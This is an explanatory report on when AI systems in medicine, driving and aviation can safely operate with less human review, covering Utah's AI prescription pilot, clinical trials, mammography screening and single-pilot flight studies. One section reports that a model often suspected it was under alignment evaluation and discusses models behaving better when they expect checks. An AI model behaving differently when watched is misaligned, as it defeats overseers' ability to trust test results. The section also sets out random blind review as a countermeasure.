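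The evidence on patients so far is thin but not alarming. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. It rated the disagreements between the system and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. It also said the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most of those measurements come in later stages. The May memo says safety and effectiveness in real use "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because people who choose the service may differ from other patients.

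Keeping the first stage longer to wait for better evidence takes up doctors' time and delays some prescriptions, but that is a much smaller loss than having no service. The memo cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with 125,000 American deaths a year, and easier renewals might prevent some of them. But patients in the first stage already get their renewals through the AI, with a doctor approving each one.

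Nolla's condition of no serious adverse events is closer to a test of patients' health, but 500 patients without such an event would only put the rate below 0.6%. Nolla's first two stages can also take as little as four and eight weeks, which is too short to reveal harms that develop over months. This may be acceptable for acne treatments, which the company describes as low-risk, but it would be much weaker evidence for a heart drug.

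### Licensing AI like a clinician

Companies currently negotiate their tests with Utah one by one. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) propose a national alternative in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They would license AI systems somewhat as states license doctors. Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania:

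1. The system passes all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and any relevant specialist exams, with scores at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It works under supervision in a clinic, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians review a set number of its cases.
3. It receives a licence for a defined range of tasks in that setting. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
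4. The licence expires after one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would run the scheme, and its certification would bind the states. This would need an act of Congress.

The exam is probably the weakest part. A person who passes a medical exam has usually spent years with patients, so a good score is a sign of abilities the exam doesn't test. A program can score well without them. Bergman and colleagues evidently don't rely on the exam alone, since supervised work follows it.

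Supervising a system where it will be used is more informative than results from elsewhere. Bergman gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. He says hospitals learned from it that a vendor's good results may not carry over to their own patients.

A program's licence also covers far more patients than a doctor's. A newly qualified doctor with an undetected 1.2% rate of harmful errors might make 24 such errors in 2,000 cases a year. A program with the same rate and a million cases would make 12,000. A program in wide use therefore needs more supervised cases than a doctor does. One option is to let the licence cover more patients as the program's record grows.

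### Evidence from driverless cars

Driverless taxis have a much larger record. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates for the company Waymo's cars, which had nobody in the driver's seat, and for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Up to January 2025, the driverless cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87–99%). They also had significantly fewer crashes causing serious injury, and no type of crash was significantly more common.

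The study counted crashes, which is better evidence than agreement with an expert because nobody had to judge whether a human would have steered the same way. It also covered enough miles to separate the results by type of crash, whereas Utah's first stage can't separate results by drug.

Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, and they had to estimate the human crash rate, which is difficult because people often don't report minor crashes. The cars drove in only a few American cities, so the results may not hold in heavy snow or on country roads. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, while the aim in British law is for automated cars to be as safe as a careful and competent driver.

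Even 56.7 million miles is too few to compare deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about 0.7 deaths over that distance. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than the human one. Waymo's fleet has driven much further since January 2025, but Waymo has also changed the software in that time.

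### Updates

A record of good results applies to the version of the machine that produced it. A company can replace a model overnight, much faster than doctors change, and an update that improves average performance can introduce a new kind of error.

Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings, and for clinical results to feed back into its training, but it doesn't require the company to repeat the first stage after an update. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which, as TechTarget summarises it, vendors may significantly change an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* describes checks by independent experts throughout a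 system's use, and the office also expects regular public reports giving each pilot's current phase, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

One possible change is already in view. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many referrals overly cautious. In every 1,000 requests, the system passes 280 to a doctor, about 87 of them needlessly. An update that approved those 87 would probably also approve some of the other 193, where the doctors agreed that a human was needed. The 91% agreement rate says nothing about these cases, because the old version never recommended renewing them. (The state said it was in no hurry to reduce the caution.)

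Repeating every stage after every update would be slow, and companies might put off updates that fix dangerous faults. A faster method is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and have doctors review only those where the answers differ. If an update changes 2% of decisions, a random sample of 250 decisions would include only about five changed ones. If doctors instead review 250 changed decisions and find no failures, the failure rate among changed decisions is below 1.2%, so the update adds fewer than 240 failures per million decisions overall.

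Comparing a new version with the old one on past cases works best when both receive the same information. A chatbot that interviews patients is harder to test this way, because the new version may ask different questions and nobody knows how the earlier patients would have answered them. A substantial change to the interview is a good reason to bring back full review for a while.

### When a model suspects a test

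The rule of three also assumes that the machine behaves the same way in tests as in use. Some AI models now often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

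A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes test results misleading only if the model behaves better when it expects a check and expects one more often in tests than in real work. Suppose such a model never fails in tests but fails in 2% of real cases. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.03%, but the true rate in use would be more than 60 times higher. More tests of the same kind would push the estimate even further below the true rate.

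Utah's evidence is less vulnerable to this problem than a laboratory test because it comes from real patients. But the stages still differ in whether a doctor must approve each prescription, and a capable model that could detect this might behave differently once approval was no longer required. This is a remote worry for a system that renews blood pressure tablets, but a more serious one for an AI agent with wide access to a company's computers.

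A simple precaution is to pick cases for review at random, after the machine has decided them, and to give the machine no sign of which stage it is in. The machine then can't perform well only in the cases that a person will check. Reviewers could also compare results from before and after the company drops full review, since a sudden rise in errors would suggest that the earlier record no longer applies.

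## Whether doctors should still review medical AI

Most medical AI systems advise a doctor, who then decides. In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, in which Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that patients will soon do better if the doctor stays out of the decision. They consider five tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They write that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at all five, and that AI alone is likely to do such work better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI.

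They expect the gap to grow because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes their forecast that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. The claim doesn't cover surgery, childbirth or other physical work.

Two of the four have money at stake. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, an online primary care company run by his son Neal. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Neal describing Curai's mission as "proving AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine". Emanuel is a bioethicist who also co-wrote the proposal to license clinical AI. Their main opponent, the American Medical Association (AMA), has a stake too, since it represents the doctors whose work is in question.

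*RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports a similar claim by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

### The evidence behind the claim

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite:

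- Doctors compared AMIE, Google's medical interviewing system, with human doctors in 159 simulated consultations. They rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, and the human doctors 50% of the time.
- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 doctors managed 15.9% on 302 of them.
- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors did.
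- In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care.

Only the insulin trial measured outcomes in real patients, and it covers one narrow task. The Microsoft comparison also handicapped the doctors by making them work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, which they blame partly on liability, regulation and payment rules that make it hard to test AI alone in a working clinic.

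Their case against human review relies on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people lowered the accuracy of machines that outperformed them. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. That finding is weaker evidence against human review than it may seem, because a doctor who adds nothing to the AI's accuracy wastes money but doesn't make care worse.

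Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it will tend to add errors. The break-even formula for human review supports this. At that accuracy, a reviewer who catches 40% of the AI's errors does more harm than good if they wrongly overturn more than about one right decision in 2,500. But the best AI scores in recent trials are between 90% and 97%, mostly on tidy cases. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer could wrongly overturn about one right decision in 23 and still break even. Emanuel's argument therefore holds at 99.9% accuracy, but nobody has yet shown that AI is that accurate in general medicine. It may well reach that level on some tasks by 2030.

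### Trials of doctors with and without AI

The standard example of doctors failing to benefit from AI is a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024). They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that about half of the 50 were residents (doctors in specialist training). Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did.

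Doctors benefited more in later trials. Goh and colleagues (2025) tested decisions about managing patients, and McDuff and colleagues (2025) asked doctors and a Google model to list up to ten possible diagnoses for published hospital cases. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured process, in which the clinician and the AI each gave an opinion and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The figures for the other three trials come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*.

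| Trial | Participants | Written cases | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | 50 | Diagnosis, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025) | 92 | Management, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025) | 20 | Diagnosis, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 70 | Diagnosis | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

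Doctors using AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of the four trials. Using AI closed about a tenth of the gap between unaided doctors and the AI in the first trial, about nine-tenths in the second, and roughly half or more in the other two. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the remaining gap between doctors using AI and the AI alone could be due to chance.

That variation suggests the loss depends partly on how people use the AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a short article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative AI system. Practice and better workflows may therefore reduce the loss. There is less reason to expect them to make doctors using AI score higher than the AI alone, which doctors would need to do to justify their time on accuracy grounds.

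Other recent studies compare doctors with AI without testing the two working together. Liévin and colleagues (2026) had 21 primary care doctors and a Google model each manage 100 simulated patients over several visits. Judges considered the plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of the AI's cases and 72% of the doctors'. The doctors had to work by text chat, which was unfamiliar to them and probably lowered their scores.

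Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested AI in conditions closer to ordinary practice. DHInsights reports that five of their six experiments used published cases and earlier studies, while the sixth used electronic records from Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston. At triage, OpenAI's o1 gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis for 51 of 76 emergency patients (67.1%), and doctors did so for 42 (55.3%). The records were real and messy, but the AI was giving a second opinion on text that hospital staff had already written.

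All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But a model with a high average score can still give dangerous advice. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also describes a test of 31 language models on 100 real requests for a specialist's opinion. The advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model, and a model's scores on tests of medical knowledge predicted its safety only moderately well.

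### From written cases to real patients

Whoever writes up a medical case does part of a doctor's work by choosing which facts to include. Robert Wachter, a doctor who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when given well-chosen facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. He has doubted that AI can get those facts from a patient as well as a doctor can, although he expects it to learn. His evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an Oxford study in which 1,298 members of the public, some helped by a chatbot, worked through ten medical scenarios. The chatbots diagnosed much less accurately when participants described the case to them than when given the written version.

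In their reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. In one scenario the patient had the worst headache of their life, but a participant told the chatbot about a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that a real patient would not have made that mistake.

This objection is reasonable, but it also applies to their own evidence. The patients in the AMIE study were actors, who had a script and nothing to fear from the diagnosis. Real patients forget things, play down symptoms and leave out what embarrasses them.

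Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor who could see that recommendation then saw the patient and made their own. The AI's recommendations were better than the doctors'. This study comes closer than any of the others to testing the *JAMA* claim, because it compares AI alone with a doctor who has AI, on patients who were actually ill. But some doctors may not have read the AI's advice, so some visits may have compared the AI with an unaided doctor. The study also did not establish whose recommendations would have left patients healthier.

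AMIE clearly outperformed doctors in tests with actors, but its advantage was smaller when it was later tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), it interviewed people with urgent complaints at an American primary care practice. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were about as good overall as those of the practice's doctors. Matching them is impressive, because AMIE used only a text chat and didn't have the patients' medical records.

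Wachter also objects that doctors do more than diagnose and prescribe. He compares them to a hotel doorman, whose other duties the hotel may discover only after replacing him with an automatic door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, while doctors often make serious mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that about 5% of American adults who receive outpatient care, some 12 million people a year, get a wrong or missed diagnosis.

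The AMA's position is similar to Wachter's but more absolute. It calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that the technology should assist doctors. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop". He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine.

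Whyte's two points explain why the dispute persists, but neither shows that a doctor's review makes an AI's diagnosis more accurate. The doorman argument supports keeping a doctor to examine the patient, explain the options and find out what the patient wants, but a hospital could keep that doctor and still let AI make the final diagnosis.

### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI advice involving 9,691 real patients at 16 primary care clinics around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Most of the staff who treat patients there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors. The trial randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an AI tool and 51 to work without it. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* explains that the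 tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes in the background. It showed a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful, and the officer decided what to do.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool may have made no difference to treatment failure.

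Sumant Ranji, a doctor who has responded to the *JAMA* article, uses this trial in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* to call for comparisons that measure patients' health and experience before anyone removes the doctor. Hospitals have spent decades measuring whether staff follow good procedures, and have often found that better scores did not mean healthier patients. Most of the studies that favour AI also measure procedure, such as whether the AI asks the right questions, orders the right tests or follows the guidelines.

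His caution is justified, although the trial could hardly have found a large benefit. Most of the patients had fevers or infections, and about 98% of them avoided treatment failure without the tool. Detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

Another result from the trial supports the other side. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged that the officer's choice was not clinically justified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases in which the officer fully followed the advice, the choice was unjustified in at least 521 of the other 805, or 65%.

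Emanuel and colleagues could fairly say that people wasted good advice, but that doesn't prove the AI would have done better alone. The panel looked only at cases where the AI had raised an alarm, so its ratings don't show how often the AI missed a problem that an officer noticed. The panel also rated 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a system working alone would have acted on all of them. To settle the question, a trial would need to include a group of patients whom the AI treats without an officer's approval.

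### Eye screening without a specialist

People with diabetes need regular eye checks because diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Since 2018, American clinics have been able to screen for this damage without a specialist's review, using an AI system cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. The system examines photographs of the retina and decides by itself whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the trial behind the clearance, which tested 900 people with diabetes, the system detected 87.2% of those with retinal disease and correctly identified 90.7% of those without it.

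Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and 100 have the disease. The system refers 87 of those 100 and misses 13. It also refers about 84 healthy people. A specialist will see all 171 people it refers and can correct the false alarms, while nobody checks the other 829. So the system's decision is final only when it clears someone, and about 1.6% of the people it clears have the disease.

That error rate would be alarming in a test for heart attacks, but it is easier to accept for a disease that usually develops slowly, in patients who should return for another check. Patients also get an answer during an ordinary clinic visit, and some of them would never have made a separate appointment with a specialist. Better access is as much a reason to remove the doctor's review here as accuracy is.

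### Which reading breast screening has dropped

The strongest evidence for reducing human review comes from breast screening, where a large randomised trial followed women long enough to count the cancers that screening missed. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.

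*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that two radiologists still read every mammogram that scored 10, but the trial dropped the second reading for lower-risk women, whose mammograms scored 1 to 9. No woman got her result from AI alone, and the radiologists could see the AI's findings while they read.

About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If the other 10% got two readings, the average was 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The reduction measured in the trial was 44%.

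Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). An interval cancer is one doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
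| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that interval cancers would not rise by 20% or more. It met that aim, because the highest plausible increase was 18%. Dropping the second reading cut radiologists' reading work by nearly half, with no sign that more cancers were missed.

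It is less clear whether AI also saved lives, because MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. A later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers anyway, and treating those earlier may help. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating them does harm. MASAI did not measure this overdiagnosis.

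Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested a bigger cut. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. The study counted both results as no worse than standard reading. AI alone may therefore be good enough to read mammograms, but these figures don't support the prediction that a human makes it worse. If anything, the radiologist helped the AI find more cancers. (Two readers who can each raise a suspicion will naturally find more than one, so this advantage has to be weighed against any extra false alarms.)

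Screening suits this approach unusually well because the task is narrow, the images are similar, and every programme already records which women later develop cancer. General practices have no similar record of outcomes for most of their decisions.

### Delegating some cases to AI

Deferral can also account for how much harm an error would do. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose sending each case to AI alone, a clinician alone, or a clinician who sees the AI's answer.

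Earlier methods for deciding when an AI should defer to a clinician relied mainly on the AI's confidence. Jia and colleagues think this is too simple, because AI systems are often overconfident and some decisions need a person even when the AI is sure. They would also consider the type of task, the patient's history, the stakes of the decision, and the kinds of mistakes the AI and clinicians each tend to make.

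Their example is COBIx, software that examines biopsies from the large bowel. A doctor takes these during an endoscopy, such as a colonoscopy. Around 30–40% of the biopsies turn out to be normal, and the software would report some of those by itself:

| Situation | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The software is confident that the biopsy is normal, and the endoscopy looked normal | AI alone |
| The software is confident that the biopsy is normal, but the endoscopy looked abnormal | A pathologist |
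| The software is confident that the biopsy is abnormal | A pathologist who sees the AI's answer |
| The software is not confident | A pathologist who can ask for the AI's answer |
| The slide is unsuitable, or the patient's history suggests a disease the software can't recognise | A pathologist alone |

The endoscopy makes this design better than a confidence threshold because it gives the hospital a second source of information that the software didn't use. Suppose the software calls 1% of diseased biopsies normal, and the endoscopy also looks normal in a tenth of those cases. Only one diseased biopsy in 1,000 would then be reported as normal without a pathologist seeing it. The endoscopy doesn't provide this protection for diseases that are hard to see by either method. Jia and colleagues give the example of spirochetosis, a bacterial infection that barely changes the tissue, and would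 rely on a doctor suspecting it beforehand.

They raise two problems with their own proposal. Normal biopsies are quick to read, so removing a third of the cases removes much less than a third of the work. Pathologists also learn what normal tissue looks like from easy cases, so a trainee who sees mostly disease may start to see disease in normal tissue.

The biopsy scheme is a proposal, and three of its authors have financial ties to Histofy, a pathology software company. In an earlier breast-screening study they cite, a similar division of work raised sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with unaided radiologists, but that study used old images. They also write that regulators have approved no medical AI for autonomous use, overlooking the American eye-screening system. The idea still fits the evidence better than a general rule for or against review. Eye screening and MASAI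 both kept people for the cases most likely to show disease and cut their work on the rest.

### Where no doctor is available

These comparisons assume that a doctor would otherwise do the job, but in some places the only alternative to a machine's reading of a scan is no reading at all. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans "Out of the Loop"?*, point out that in some places the backlog is so long that nobody ever reads a patient's scan.

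A program can be less accurate than a doctor and still be worth using where no doctor is available. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a treatable disease, and a radiologist would find 90 of them while a program would find 75. In a well-staffed hospital, replacing the radiologist with the program would leave 15 more patients undiagnosed. Where there is no radiologist, the program would diagnose 75 patients who would otherwise be missed, which is a net benefit as long as its false alarms don't do more harm than those diagnoses do good.

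Muyskens and colleagues would remove human review provided the machine is at least as good as a human expert, an error carries little risk, and the gain in wellbeing is large. Their example is a program, which one of them helped develop, that measures narrowing of the spinal canal on scans. With a radiologist checking its work, it cut reporting time from about ten minutes to three. They would eventually let it work without the radiologist, because the narrowing isn't life-threatening and a surgeon would still see the patient before operating.

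Their first condition seems too strict for a place without radiologists, since their own argument about unread scans would justify using a program somewhat worse than an expert. Their second condition is harder to meet in such a place. In Singapore, where the program comes from, a surgeon can catch its mistakes. A region short of radiologists is probably short of surgeons too, so an error is more likely to reach the patient.

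A shortage of doctors also doesn't reduce the need for local evidence. Agweyu and colleagues warn that language models learn mostly from the health systems of rich countries and may misjudge which diseases are common elsewhere and which treatments a clinic can provide. Their trial took place where AI should have the most to offer, and any benefit to patients was small. Letting AI decide who should travel to a distant doctor is a safer first step than letting it prescribe. The doctor can correct a false alarm, and a patient whom the AI misses may be no worse off than before, provided that being told nothing is wrong doesn't discourage them from seeking help later.

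## Why aviation keeps its pilots and how it differs from medicine

European rules require two pilots on airline flights in any jet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Long flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can sleep in turns. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone while the other sleeps during the cruise, when the autopilot does most of the flying. This arrangement, called extended minimum-crew operations, could reduce the number of pilots a long flight needs. A more distant proposal, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

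The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assesses whether flying the cruise with one pilot would be as safe as flying it with two. The project team interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots, and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. The resting pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up properly and get a briefing.

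Pilots already fly alone for short periods. One pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to recover, and either may leave to use the toilet. The proposal would make these periods much longer and move the sleeping pilot out of reach.

### The hazards of flying alone

If a pilot faints or becomes confused, the other pilot usually notices. In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacity, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that detects the same range of problems. Eye trackers may not work reliably in all lighting or with sunglasses, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies. A member of the cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed between checks would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights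 have no cabin crew.

A monitoring system would also have to avoid false alarms. Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in 100,000 shifts, and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 1,000. It would wake the other pilot unnecessarily about 100 times for every real emergency, and crews might stop taking it seriously.

Fatigue is a more common problem than collapse. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports that nearly 77% of the pilots surveyed had experienced such "microsleeps" in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, ran the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it.

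The survey can support either side. If a lone pilot nods off, nobody is there to notice, but if so many pilots doze already, the second pilot is a weaker safeguard than regulators assume. The proposal would also give pilots more chances to sleep, though Rutten and colleagues couldn't tell whether pilots would be better rested overall.

The other pilot isn't immediately ready to help after being woken. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and most of the pilots in one experiment found it hard to stick to a fixed recovery period during an emergency. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have only 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

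The lone pilots' workload was comfortable in normal flight but sometimes became high during a complex failure. One pilot, dealing with a sick passenger, chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace this kind of cross-checking. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because the lone pilot has to stay strapped in and healthy pilots go only a little over two hours between them.

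Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as without one. However, few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. The proposal therefore failed the evidence test, though this doesn't prove that it is more dangerous.

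The benefit is uncertain too. Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless regulators relax the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators plan to. The European Cockpit Association argues that the proposal's whole purpose is to stretch those limits, and that single-pilot flights would come next.

### The reaction to the study

EASA accepted the conclusion and will now concentrate its rulemaking on new technology for two-pilot cockpits. In the longer term, it might reconsider smaller crews if a "Smart Cockpit" could reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and deal with security threats. EASA would first need evidence that the technology helps in normal two-pilot flights.

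AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) describes the halt as temporary and says Airbus will probably continue its research. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association thinks the single-pilot idea has stalled for now.

Unions are still campaigning to keep at least two pilots on every passenger flight, and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign in December 2026. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload when something goes wrong and can replace each other. The unions have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but the EASA study supports all three points.

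Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, reports that the FAA recently ended a 40-year-old exemption that allowed single-pilot flying in about 1,250 business jets. *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) reports that the reasons included fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. These jets are older designs, so the decision is weak evidence about a future airliner built for one pilot. But the breaches show that a regulator can't assume crews will keep to the conditions that make a smaller crew acceptable.

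### Limits the pilot can or can't override

The number of pilots is a separate question from how much authority they have over the aircraft. Airbus and Boeing both use computers to help keep pilots from stalling or overstressing an airliner, but Airbus has traditionally given the final say to the computer and Boeing to the pilot.

On Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls, the computer overrides the pilot at certain limits in normal operation. For example, the pilot can't bank the aircraft beyond about 67 degrees or pull up so hard that the force on it exceeds 2.5 times its weight. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls push back when the pilot approaches a limit (the control wheel starts to resist at a bank of about 35 degrees), but the pilot can override the computer with enough force.

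The Airbus design lets a pilot react to an emergency without judging how hard the aircraft can safely be maneuvered. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines and came down on the Hudson River in 2009, the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. The Boeing design lets a pilot exceed a limit when staying within it would be more dangerous. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 recovered from a dive over the Pacific by pulling up at about five times the force of gravity. This damaged the aircraft, but it landed safely. A fixed limit of 2.5 times gravity might have prevented that recovery, though automatic protection might also have prevented the dive.

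A limit also works properly only if its data are accurate. In 2008, false readings of the angle of attack caused the computers on a Qantas A330 to push the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Airbus computers therefore turn off some of their protections when they detect unreliable data. But this can leave pilots without a protection they need, as on Air France 447, where the stall protection was no longer available when the copilot pulled the nose up.

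Accidents are too rare, and differ in too many other ways, to show which design is safer. A fixed limit is easier to justify when pilots almost never need to exceed it and the aircraft can detect bad data. Under either design, the pilots still decide where to go and when to land.

### When a small aircraft lands itself

Many small aircraft fly with one pilot, so if that pilot is incapacitated, there may be nobody on board who can land. Garmin's emergency automatic landing system, which the FAA first certified in 2020, is designed for this situation. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unresponsive. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, and stops the aircraft on the runway. A pilot who is able to fly can switch it off.

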